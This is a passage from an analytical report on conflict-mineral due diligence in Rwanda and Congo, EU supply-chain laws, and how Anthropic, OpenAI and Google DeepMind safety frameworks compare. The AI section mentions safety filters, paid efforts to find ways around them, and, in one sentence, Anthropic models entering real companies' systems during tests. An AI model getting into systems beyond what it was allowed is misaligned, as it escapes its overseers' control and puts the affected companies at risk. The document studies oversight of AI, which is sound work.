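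The other three smelters are Chinese, and the evidence linking each of them to Rubaya coltan is incomplete. Five traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to African Panther Resources, whose main customer was Traxys. Traxys shipped coltan to one of the smelters, Jiujiang Tanbre, but Global Witness describes those shipments only as "possibly bought in Rwanda". Trade records show that another exporter, Sunrise Metal Company, sold directly to all three smelters, but the main evidence that it dealt in Rubaya coltan is its offer to the undercover researcher. Global Witness says in one place that it has direct evidence against Sunrise and in another that it suspects the company.

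Traxys says the minerals it bought differed from Congolese ore and that it traced them to specific Rwandan mines. The three Chinese smelters also deny buying conflict minerals.

Even a careful auditor could miss smuggled ore because the audit relies on documents. For ore from high-risk places, the smelter must assess whether the named mine could have produced the amount it bought, and the auditor reviews that assessment. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and five smelters each buy 8 tonnes in one month with papers naming that mine. Each purchase looks plausible on its own, but they total 40 tonnes, so at least 30 must have come from elsewhere. According to Global Witness, auditors usually do not know which other smelters buy from the same mine, or how much.

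ITSCI could do this calculation for the ore it tags, and says it checks plausibility for individual mines and transactions. It will not publish its mine-level data, citing commercial confidentiality, so nobody else can repeat the check. The OECD's narrow definition of confidential information does not obviously cover how much a mine produces.

In *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026), RMI rejected the findings, saying that isolated shipping records cannot reliably show where ore came from, when miners extracted it or how long it sat in a warehouse. It also said it had given smelters and assessors more guidance and training over the past three years. In letters to Global Witness, RMI cited at least one shipment that spent more than 12 months in storage, and said that some shipments from 2024 and 2025 might not come up for review until 2026. It declined to identify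 the stored shipment, again citing confidentiality.

These delays may well explain why two of the smelters' audit reports indicate no sourcing from high-risk areas, although trade data show both smelters receiving Rwandan coltan during the period. The delays are a reasonable defence of the individual auditors, but they also mean that a brand consulting the list in 2025 may be relying on a judgement about ore from 2023, before M23 took the mines.

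RMI is now discussing how to use broader trade data, which would help with adding up purchases across smelters. The discussion suggests that RMI accepts there is a problem to fix.

### ITSCI's export figures

ITSCI mainly defends itself by comparing its own records with official Rwandan data and arguing that the growth in Rwanda's exports in 2025 happened outside its scheme.

| Ore | Change in exports with ITSCI tags, 2024–2025 | Change in official exports, 2024–2025 |
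|---|---|---|
| Tin | −6% (−228 tonnes) | +58% (+2,841 tonnes) |
| Tantalum | −13% (−316 tonnes) | +9% (+212 tonnes) |
| Tungsten | −18% (−273 tonnes) | +10% (+268 tonnes) |
| All three | −11% (−817 tonnes) | +33% (+3,308 tonnes) |

The 11% fall contrasts sharply with the 33% rise, but most of the rise is in tin. ITSCI itself assumes that the official tin figures include metal from a Rwandan smelter outside its scheme that has been producing much more. The gap for coltan is smaller but still supports ITSCI's argument. Global Witness gives a larger increase in official coltan exports, about 15%, which would strengthen that argument.

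These figures are good evidence that ITSCI no longer covers nearly all of Rwanda's coltan. They do not show that ITSCI avoided tagging smuggled coltan in 2024, the year M23 took Rubaya, when 2,354 of the 2,384 tonnes officially exported carried its tags. If large amounts of smuggled coltan went through official channels that year, nearly all of it must have been tagged by ITSCI. A falling total also does not prove that the remaining ore is clean.

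ITSCI argues that the 2024 figures count against the UN's estimate of 120 tonnes smuggled a month. At that rate, smuggling from May to December would have come to 960 tonnes, but tagged coltan rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that the 2023 figure already included a lot of smuggled ore, so the increase understates the total. Other countries also reported importing over 2,900 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2024, about 500 more than Rwanda reported exporting, which suggests that some coltan left Rwanda unrecorded. Trade statistics are imprecise, so neither argument settles how much was smuggled.

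### Exporters that change schemes

By its own count, ITSCI has suspended six exporters in Rwanda. It has also stopped giving tags to mining companies that used several schemes at once without proper controls. In 2025 it recorded 184 incidents involving implausible production or misused tags, 44 of them at level 1. Global Witness reports a figure of 70 from an earlier ITSCI letter, which may have covered a smaller area.

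ITSCI suspended African Panther Resources in March 2025 for due diligence failures but reinstated it three months later. ITSCI did not reply when Global Witness asked why. Kanzamin had a level 1 incident and was still a member when Global Witness published its report.

Other exporters suspended by ITSCI could turn to another traceability scheme, Better Mining. ITSCI suspended Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and Better Mining began working with the company that month. Space Mining was already working with Better Mining when ITSCI suspended the exporter in October 2025. Sunrise applied to Better Mining after its suspension in April 2025. That same month, a new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began working with Better Mining. The new company listed Sunrise's address in its corporate documents and sold coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers.

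ITSCI's membership records and Better Mining's letters document when the exporters moved between schemes. It is less certain that conflict coltan moved with them. Traders told Global Witness that Philbert and Space Mining bought Rubaya coltan while working with Better Mining, but this does not prove that Better Mining tagged it.

Better Mining denies tagging any conflict-affected coltan. It says it vets new members, monitors sites, controls its tags and has outside auditors. It also says that Global Witness has provided no evidence of such ore entering its system, and that it has made no decision on Sunrise and has given it no tags. Better Mining does not publish its members or its incidents, so outsiders have little information to test this denial against.

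Competition between schemes at Rubaya lets exporters get around a suspension, and it penalizes ITSCI for being strict, because ITSCI loses tonnage every time it withholds tags. A shared list of suspended exporters that every scheme agreed to respect would remove much of this problem. Competition could also raise standards if buyers preferred the stricter scheme.

Buyers can also switch suppliers. Traxys stopped receiving coltan from African Panther five days after the suspension, and within seven weeks it was buying from two exporters new to the trade. One of them, Rani Mining, was the other company that had offered to buy coltan from the undercover researcher. Traxys says it signed both contracts before the suspension and stopped buying Rwandan tantalum in May 2025.

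### The chemical test

Tags and audits both depend on someone telling the truth about where a bag of ore came from. German scientists developed a test, called the analytical fingerprint, that instead checks the origin of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from its chemical composition. It cost millions of dollars to develop, and according to Global Witness, nobody has ever used it for its intended purpose.

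Global Witness says Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the test and has questioned its reliability. The refusal remains an allegation because its source is one unnamed expert involved in the matter. It is consistent, though, with a report by UN experts that Rwanda also opposed a regional inquiry into mineral smuggling.

Companies already use similar methods when they want to. Kyocera AVX, a large electronic components maker, told Global Witness that it had created a programme to determine the origin of minerals and then stopped buying from a Rwandan exporter it suspected of selling smuggled ore. The trader Halcyon cites "geo-fingerprinting" as evidence that coltan it bought in North Kivu did not come from Rubaya. Such tests are therefore practical for at least some buyers, although mixing ore from several mines would make the results harder to interpret.

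The metal content of coltan is a cheaper warning sign, since exporters usually have a laboratory measure it before shipping. Global Witness saw a result showing more than 41% tantalum in one sample, much more than Rwandan coltan typically contains. The laboratory company declined to comment. A high reading does not prove that ore is Congolese, but it would be a reasonable trigger for the full test.

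### Whether money affects the checks

Global Witness blames a conflict of interest at ITSCI for many of these failures. The scheme is supposed to stop bad ore, but the trade associations that ran it represent companies that profit from buying ore. All eight smelters in the 2026 investigation belong to both ITSCI and the tantalum association. ITSCI replied that it operates as a non-profit and that its committee represented associations, not individual companies.

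The ties are documented, but it is much harder to show that they made ITSCI more lenient. A former Pact manager says the secretariat regularly left out serious incidents involving some of Rwanda's largest exporters. The day after SMB announced it was leaving, ITSCI also published three reports on SMB incidents that had happened more than two months earlier. Global Witness sees this as punishment. ITSCI rejects the accusations. Its recent suspensions lost it business, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the ties made it more lenient.

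The new non-profit body may make ITSCI's decisions more independent, but it will not remove the conflict of interest if the money still comes from companies that want their ore to pass. A later section covers experiments on who pays the auditor, which are better evidence on this than anything from Rwanda.

### Whether buyers should leave Rwanda

Global Witness recommends that companies stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they directly check the coltan's origin and grade before export. ITSCI calls this "blanket disengagement" and says it contradicts the OECD guidance, under which companies should judge the risk in each supply chain.

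ITSCI is right that the guidance does not call for buyers to abandon a whole country. Rwanda does have coltan mines, and a boycott would hurt honest Rwandan diggers much as one hurt Congolese diggers in 2011. But if five of the seven largest exporters have bought ore from Rubaya, and buyers cannot use tags to tell the exporters' Rwandan ore from the rest, most purchases carry the kind of risk for which buyers should stop under the guidance. The best argument for wider use of the chemical test is that it would let buyers keep legitimate mines as suppliers.

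Apple has gone further than Global Witness recommends. It told its suppliers that their smelters must suspend purchases of all four metals from both Congo and Rwanda, because it was concerned that industry certification was no longer adequate. Smelters usually mix ore from different places, so it is unclear how Apple can tell whether they have complied. Apple has also stopped naming its smelters in its SEC filings, which makes it harder for anyone else to check.

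## European laws that add fines and liability

The US rule pressures companies mainly through embarrassment. Between 2017 and 2024, European lawmakers made due diligence itself compulsory, in some cases with fines or compensation for victims. There is little evidence so far that these stronger duties have worked better than disclosure. The one law that deals specifically with conflict minerals covers few companies, and national authorities were slow to check them. The EU cut back its broadest law before any company had to comply with it.

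### Four laws compared

| Law | Companies covered | Main duty | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Conflict Minerals Regulation (applied from 2021) | Importers of 3TG ores and metals above a yearly volume | Follow the OECD's five steps, including an outside audit | National authorities, after the event | Each country sets its own rules |
| French duty of vigilance law (2017) | Those with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Publish and carry out a plan covering subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers | Courts, if someone sues | Court orders, and damages for harm that proper vigilance would have prevented |
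| German Supply Chain Act (2021) | Those with 1,000 employees in Germany | Check their own operations and direct suppliers, and others if there are signs of abuse | A federal agency | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for large companies, and exclusion from public contracts |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024), as first passed | Those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Find and address harm to people and the environment along the supply chain | National authorities and courts | Fines, and damages to victims |

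The minerals regulation turned the OECD's voluntary guidance into law for EU importers. *The EU conflict minerals regulation* (2023), by IPIS, a Belgian research institute that has studied mining in Congo for many years, calls this the regulation's innovation. The duty covers imports of the metal but not of products that contain it. A company that imports tantalum powder into the EU has to investigate its source, while a company that imports phones with tantalum capacitors does not. The legal scholar Macchi considers this exemption for companies further down the supply chain the regulation's most important flaw. The US rule covers phone brands, but it requires much less of them than the EU regulation requires of importers.

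French lawmakers also wanted fines of up to €10 million. The Constitutional Council struck these down in 2017 because the law described the duties too vaguely to punish anyone for breaking them. The German act includes fines but gives victims no new right to sue.

### The minerals regulation in practice

Customs data for 2022 showed 8,286 EU importers of the four metals. Only 477 of them, about 6%, imported enough to have obligations under the regulation, according to the European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024). The EU set the thresholds to capture at least 95% of the volume, which seems reasonable for tin but is more worrying for gold, because a quantity below the threshold can still be worth a lot of money.

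By the end of June 2023, two and a half years after the duties began, 22 of the 27 member states had reported on their enforcement. Twelve had planned or started checks, and France was only running pilots. Poland did not pass the law it needed for its checks until March 2024. Most of the other states that reported had found no importer above the thresholds.

The checks showed that most importers relied on industry schemes. In most checks on these importers, the company could not tell the authority which country its minerals came from. This breaches the regulation, whereas an American company can lawfully report that it does not know.

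It is unclear how much that matters to the importer. An authority that finds a breach can order the company to correct it, and each member state decides what other consequences a breach can have. The European Commission's review mentions no fine against any importer, but it covers only the first round of checks. The Commission also reports a shortage of qualified auditors and puts the cost of an audit at €8,000 to €10,000.

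Outsiders could do little to help. Most member states chose not to publish the names of the importers they supervise, according to *New report shows diverging implementation at EU Member States’ level*, a statement from CIDSE, a group of Catholic charities. A campaigner with evidence against an importer may therefore be unable to find out whether the regulation applies to it, whereas anyone can look up an American filer.

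### Effects in producing countries

Researchers working for the Commission interviewed people in Congo and Colombia to find out whether the regulation had changed anything at the mines. Many knew the OECD guidance, and those in Congo also knew the American law, but few had heard of the European one. The researchers found no effect that they could attribute to it. Their search was not very thorough, because the fieldwork in Congo covered Kinshasa and Kindu, which are both outside the Kivus.

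IPIS's reply to the review, *EU acknowledges shortcomings of Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2024), calls the regulation's impact "almost negligible". IPIS reads the Commission as partly blaming newer laws for diluting the regulation's influence, and rejects that explanation. The dates support IPIS, since the Commission's research ended in mid-2023 and the due diligence directive passed a year later. But the Commission mostly makes a milder argument, that nobody can separate the regulation's effects from those of other efforts to promote due diligence.

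A simpler explanation is that the EU buys very little directly from Congo. In 2022 it bought 7% of Congo's tantalum exports, 3% of its tungsten and almost none of its tin or gold. Most of the metal goes to smelters outside the EU, and much of it reaches Europe inside finished products, which the regulation does not cover.

The Commission's trade figures are also poor evidence that Europe has cleaned up its supply. They put the share of the EU's 2023 tantalum imports that came directly from countries on its list of high-risk areas at only 0.04%. IPIS calls this evidently inaccurate because most tantalum comes from Congo or Rwanda. The share is low partly because Congolese ore smelted in China counts as Chinese and Rwanda is not on the list. But the same table puts the EU's tantalum imports at €4.1 billion, more than 100 times the value of Congo's tantalum exports the year before, probably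 because the customs category includes other products.

The figure also cannot show whether European buyers left risky countries, because it covers only one year. The Commission did not measure withdrawal, so the best evidence on it still comes from the American rule.

### Six years to recognise one scheme

The EU planned to make compliance easier by publishing a list of responsible smelters. An importer that bought only from listed smelters would not need its own audit. The Commission could not draw up the list until it had recognised at least one industry scheme, and recognition took much longer than the EU probably intended.

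The Responsible Minerals Initiative applied to the European Commission in June 2019 for recognition of its smelter audits. In January 2022 the Commission told it that the programme did not meet all the criteria. It applied again that May, and the Commission finished a favourable draft assessment in March 2023. OECD staff agreed with the method three months later. The Commission issued its formal decision, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025), in October 2025.

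The EU's first refusal suggests that officials were not simply approving whatever industry gave them. The timing of the approval is less reassuring, because the draft assessment was finished a year before M23 captured Rubaya. The decision does not mention the smuggling that followed, although the programme had by then passed all eight of the smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan.

The recognition is also limited to smelters that import minerals into the EU, and it does not change the duties of companies that import finished metal. The European Commission's *Glossary of technical terms* explains that those companies can still avoid an audit of their own if they can show, for example through the smelters' audit reports, that their smelters comply.

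The smelter list still did not exist when the Commission announced the decision in *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025). According to *How EU Regulations Are Changing 3TG Conflict Minerals Compliance*, an article by the software vendor Z2Data, a second review of the regulation is under way, and the Commission sought contractors for it in June 2026.

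### What a French court asked of La Poste

No authority supervises compliance with the French law, so lawsuits determine what it requires. The Paris Judicial Court gave its first ruling on the content of a vigilance plan on 5 December 2023, more than six years after the law passed. The union SUD PTT had sued La Poste, the French postal group, after undocumented migrants were found working for subcontractors of its parcel businesses.

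La Poste had published a plan, and the union argued that it was too thin to count. The court largely agreed and ordered four changes:

- La Poste had to produce a map that identified, analysed and ranked its risks. The existing one was so general that a reader could not tell which parts of the business created which dangers.
- It had to assess its subcontractors against the specific risks on that map.
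- It had to set up its system for reporting abuses after consulting the unions.
- It had to publish a genuine way of monitoring whether its measures worked.

For example, a plan that rates labour abuse among suppliers as a "high" risk and states that the company sends all suppliers a code of conduct would probably fail. A better plan would identify the risk of illegal employment from outsourced parcel sorting, rank it against other risks, describe how the company checks the sorting firms, and report what the checks found.

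The union also asked the court to impose specific measures against illegal subcontracting and to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers. The court refused, on the view that a judge can require a company to write a more concrete and effective plan but cannot write the measures for it. It also declined to add a daily penalty for delay. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in June 2025.

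This review is more demanding than anything in the American system, where nobody routinely judges the quality of a company's account of its risks, but it is still a review of a document. The ruling required La Poste to find out more about its subcontractors, which may well have changed its conduct, although the court did not have to decide whether any worker was better off.

### What the Omnibus changed

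The Commission proposed cuts to the due diligence directive on 26 February 2025, less than a year after the directive became law. Negotiators agreed on a text that December, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Omnibus I* (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, did not amend the minerals regulation.

| | 2024 directive | After the Omnibus |
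|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Routine review of due diligence | Every year | Every five years |
| Last resort with a harmful supplier | End the relationship | Suspend the relationship |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Liability to victims | An EU-wide rule | National law |
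| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |

A company with €1.5 billion in turnover could therefore be fined at most €45 million. Under the earlier rules, each country would have had to set the maximum fine for such a company at €75 million or more. The Omnibus also abolished the duty to adopt a climate plan.

The Commission had proposed limiting most checks to direct suppliers, but the final law has no such limit. A company first looks broadly at where serious harm is most likely, using only information reasonably available to it. As a rule, it should not question its suppliers at this stage. It then investigates the worst areas in depth. If several areas are equally bad, it may begin with those involving direct suppliers. The company may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get that information elsewhere.

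This could work reasonably well for conflict minerals. UN reports on Rubaya are public, so a large carmaker that uses tantalum capacitors would have trouble explaining why its first look missed eastern Congo. But a company that never asks its suppliers may never learn of harm that nobody has written about, and under the new law, a company that followed the procedure will not be penalised for what it failed to find.

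The rule on suspension partly addresses the problem of withdrawal. Before suspending a supplier, a company has to consider whether suspension would cause clearly worse harm than the abuse. If so, it may stay, but it has to keep monitoring the abuse and reconsidering its decision. If buyers had followed such a rule in 2011, some might have stayed in Congo. The rule's weakness is that a company can also stay, without penalty, for as long as it can reasonably expect its improvement plan to succeed. By contrast, the OECD's minerals guidance gives a supplier six months to improve, and no time for the worst abuses.

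Victims lost the most from the Omnibus. Suppose a Congolese miner sues a German manufacturer in a German court. Under the usual EU rule, the court applies the law of the country where the damage happened, so Congolese law would determine whether the manufacturer owes anything. The 2024 directive would have required every member state to apply its own liability rules in such a case. The Omnibus leaves this choice to each state and drops the requirement to let unions and campaign groups sue on a victim's behalf. A victim who wins under national law still has a right to full compensation.

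As of late 2026, the directive does not yet bind any company. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write it into national law and must apply it a year later.

### The German reform and the future of the French law

According to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, Germany's cabinet proposed a reform of the Supply Chain Act in September 2025 that would ease reporting and keep penalties only for "serious cases". The draft would not change the number of companies covered or their duties towards suppliers, and the Act had no special liability to remove. The reform needed parliament's approval to become law.

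The directive may eventually matter more for Germany. The European Parliament and Council state that a country may adjust its existing law, "in particular" its scope, to match the directive. Germany could therefore raise its threshold from 1,000 employees to 5,000. The directive also bars member states from adding to its core duties, such as identifying and ranking harm, except in rules on specific products or situations. Liability is not one of these duties, so France appears free to keep its right to damages.

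### Burdens and evasion

The official case for the cuts relies on a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The biggest companies have the most influence over suppliers and can best afford the work, so starting with them makes sense. Their questionnaires also go to small suppliers that the law was not meant to cover.

Blanket questionnaires also produced unreliable smelter lists under the US rule, so asking fewer suppliers better questions would be an improvement.

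The cost argument is weaker. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin's upper estimate for the cost of the US rule is €70,000 a year. The Omnibus exempts a company with a turnover of €500 million, for which that would be 0.014% of turnover. The directive would cost more because it covers far more than the US rule's four metals, but probably not enough to threaten a company of this size.

The EU justified dropping the common liability rule by arguing that liability is better left to national governments. It did not rely on the rule's burden, which would have been a poor reason. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns on corporate abuses, points out that a single rule had also made the law clearer for companies, which may now face 27 different rules.

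Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin wrote while the EU was still considering limiting due diligence to direct suppliers, and warned that this would invite evasion. A manufacturer could buy its tantalum from a trader in a country with secretive company law. The trader would be the direct supplier and might have a clean record, while the exporter in Goma who sold it the ore would fall outside the inquiry without anyone forging a document.

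Their evidence is that traders used such places to get around the US rule. That rule was not limited to direct suppliers, so duties that reach beyond direct suppliers do not prevent evasion by themselves, and nobody has measured how much a limit would increase evasion. But a limit would let companies do openly what they now have to hide. The EU was right to reject it, although the German act comes close to it.

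### Congo's complaints against Apple

In December 2024, lawyers for the Congolese government filed criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium. The complaints relied on none of the four laws. The minerals regulation does not cover imported phones, and the due diligence directive did not yet apply to anyone.

The complaints accused the subsidiaries of handling minerals looted from Congo, helping to conceal war crimes, and deceiving consumers. The deception claim used Apple's own due diligence reports against it. Apple had told the public that it found no reasonable basis for concluding that its smelters financed armed groups. Congo's lawyers argued that the certification behind such statements was unreliable, that Apple had reason to know this, and that telling customers the supply chain was clean was therefore a deceptive commercial practice.

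In principle, this avoids the hardest problem in the field, which is tracing ore from Rubaya into a particular phone. A prosecutor would only have to show that Apple made a claim it could not support. That is still difficult because Apple worded its claim carefully, and a company can truthfully say "we found no basis for concluding" even if it did not look very hard.

Apple strongly disputed the accusations and said it had told its suppliers to stop buying from Congo and Rwanda. That is a reasonable answer about future products, but it does not settle whether Apple's earlier claims were accurate. The doubts about certification that led to the order are also similar to Congo's argument.

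French prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. An investigating judge in Belgium took it up, and the investigation was still open in late November 2025. If the Belgian case succeeds, companies will have a strong reason to check their claims before publishing them. They could also protect themselves by claiming less, since admitting that they do not know something is not deceptive.

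## The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

European lawmakers wrote the due diligence duties for conflict minerals, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own duties for dangerous abilities in AI models and can change them.

All three frameworks are detailed on paper, and Anthropic publishes far more about its own risks than phone brands publish about their tantalum. The frameworks have also changed some of what the companies do, most clearly by leading them to add filters against biological weapons to their products. However, the frameworks contain few promises to stop, and Anthropic's main one has become much more conditional since 2023. In 2026 Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems during tests, and Anthropic's framework hardly covered that kind of harm.

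### One risk from threat to publication

The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. OpenAI added a document in May 2026 on how its practices fit new laws, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026).

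Anthropic's policy deals with biological weapons as follows.

1. Threat. Anthropic describes two dangers. One is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. The other is a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
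2. Test. Staff, sometimes with outsiders, test what the model can do. The policy does not fix the tests or the pass marks.
3. Threshold. The company weighs the test results with other evidence and states whether it believes it has crossed either line.
4. Safeguard. For the lesser danger, Anthropic promises to keep filters that block dangerous requests, limit who can use the model without them, pay outsiders to look for ways around them, and protect the model from theft. For the greater danger, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses.
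5. Sign-off. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve the risk assessment and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.
6. Publication. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It can remove sensitive material but has to disclose that it did so.

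OpenAI's process is similar. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if it lets experts develop a highly dangerous new one. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set its threshold at help that would let people with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm. An internal body has to accept the case that a model is safe before the company releases it.

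The frameworks are weakest in how they link test results to thresholds. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or signal danger too early. That concern is fair, since models change faster than policies. But without a fixed standard, outsiders can rarely show that a model has failed.

Anthropic put its safeguards into practice, but not everywhere. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. This was a large gap in a central safeguard, though it does not mean that any contractor asked for dangerous help. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own Risk Report, as its policy requires for noteworthy departures from its stated practice, so the reporting step worked after the safeguard had failed.

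Anthropic has also set itself public goals, including building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that works at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

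### The frameworks against the OECD's five steps

The OECD's steps for minerals companies are a useful checklist because they cover the whole due diligence process, including the outside audit that the OECD's AI guidance made optional. The marks below are based on each company's written promises, not on how well it keeps them.

| OECD step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
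| 1. Management systems | Strong: a named officer, and protected channels for staff to report breaches | Strong: a staff advisory group, and oversight by a board committee | Weak: a short section on governance |
| 2. Risk assessment | Strong: covers the whole set of models every three to six months | Strong: tests in each category of danger it tracks | Strong: tests against set levels of ability |
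| 3. Response | Weak: firm safeguards for weapons, but a duty to delay only in limited cases | Strong: safeguards before release and a halt at the top level, subject to a competitor clause | Weak: relies on internal approval |
| 4. Third-party audit | Weak: a yearly check of procedure, and outside review in some cases | Weak: outside testing when OpenAI thinks it is warranted | Weak: outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
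| 5. Public reporting | Strong: regular reports with declared redactions | Weak: results for major releases, with much left to OpenAI | Weak: few firm duties to publish |

None of the three frameworks does well on auditing. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions for themselves. A report on a model that is dangerous only because of its biology skills does not need an outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic also promises to commission a roughly annual check on whether it followed its main procedures, but this will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Smelter audits have the same limit, as the Rubaya case showed.

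*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article on Google's latest revision, approves of the revision's tougher standard for protecting models from theft but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The same criticism would apply almost as well to OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic's policy does not promise any remedy to people its models harm, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks do not appear to either. This is partly reasonable, because the frameworks are about catastrophes, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. But a developer will probably have many smaller accidents before a catastrophe, and it could compensate the victims of those.

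The frameworks are almost as weak on consultation. Anthropic asks its staff for criticism of each Risk Report and usually asks "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". It consults these people for their knowledge, not because they would bear the risk. It is hard to say who should speak for the potential victims of a biological weapon, but hospitals and public health agencies would be a sensible start.

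OpenAI comes closest to the OECD's fixed list of harms that require a buyer to stop. If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, although OpenAI itself would decide what counts as adequate. Anthropic also lists thresholds, but crossing one mostly obliges it to explain itself. Under the OECD's model policy, by contrast, a smelter must stop buying once it finds a reasonable risk that its ore supports an armed group.

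### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the strongest promise any of the three companies has made. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

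Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ended this in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter standards are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and something similar happened in Congo in 2011, when Western buyers left and some Chinese companies kept buying at a discount. But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation, but it gave up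 the general promise in advance.

The 2026 rewrite also added requirements for Risk Reports, public goals and outside review, and in April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review. The new policy is better than the old one for readers who care mainly about information, but worse for those who care about a company's power to bind itself.

Anthropic had already loosened its rules in May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than from an employee who stole one. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or weakening a standard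 it would soon have to meet.

OpenAI's rule for releasing models changed less in April 2025 than some reports suggest. Fortune (2025) contrasted the revised framework with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release anything above "medium" risk, and reported that experts were split. But that promise, made in the first framework (OpenAI, 2023), applied to the risk left after safeguards. The 2025 version similarly lets OpenAI release a model with High capabilities if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

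OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks and sets stronger requirements for reducing them. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the new version clearly better than the old one but objects that it rarely states how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

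OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its third framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Each developer chooses its own list of risks, so two companies with access to much the same research could reach opposite conclusions.

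### What happens when a rival is careless

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them. Under OpenAI's clause, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

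Anthropic's 2025 policy reserved a similar right. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead promises to delay only if its rivals are behind or are also careful. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
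- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained, it will delay as needed until it matches their safeguards.

If Anthropic builds a highly capable model while a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. This is probably the most likely situation in a close race, and also the most dangerous. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to pause.

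OpenAI's clause is stricter as written, because in the same position OpenAI would have to keep its full safeguards until the rival's model existed and OpenAI had confirmed that the model lacked comparable protection. Anthropic's policy is better on disclosure. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as risky, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must explain how the comparison affected the decision.

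Google DeepMind has been vaguer than Anthropic or OpenAI. In its second framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It gave no test for when its adoption would depend on theirs.

### The threshold that Anthropic crossed in November 2026

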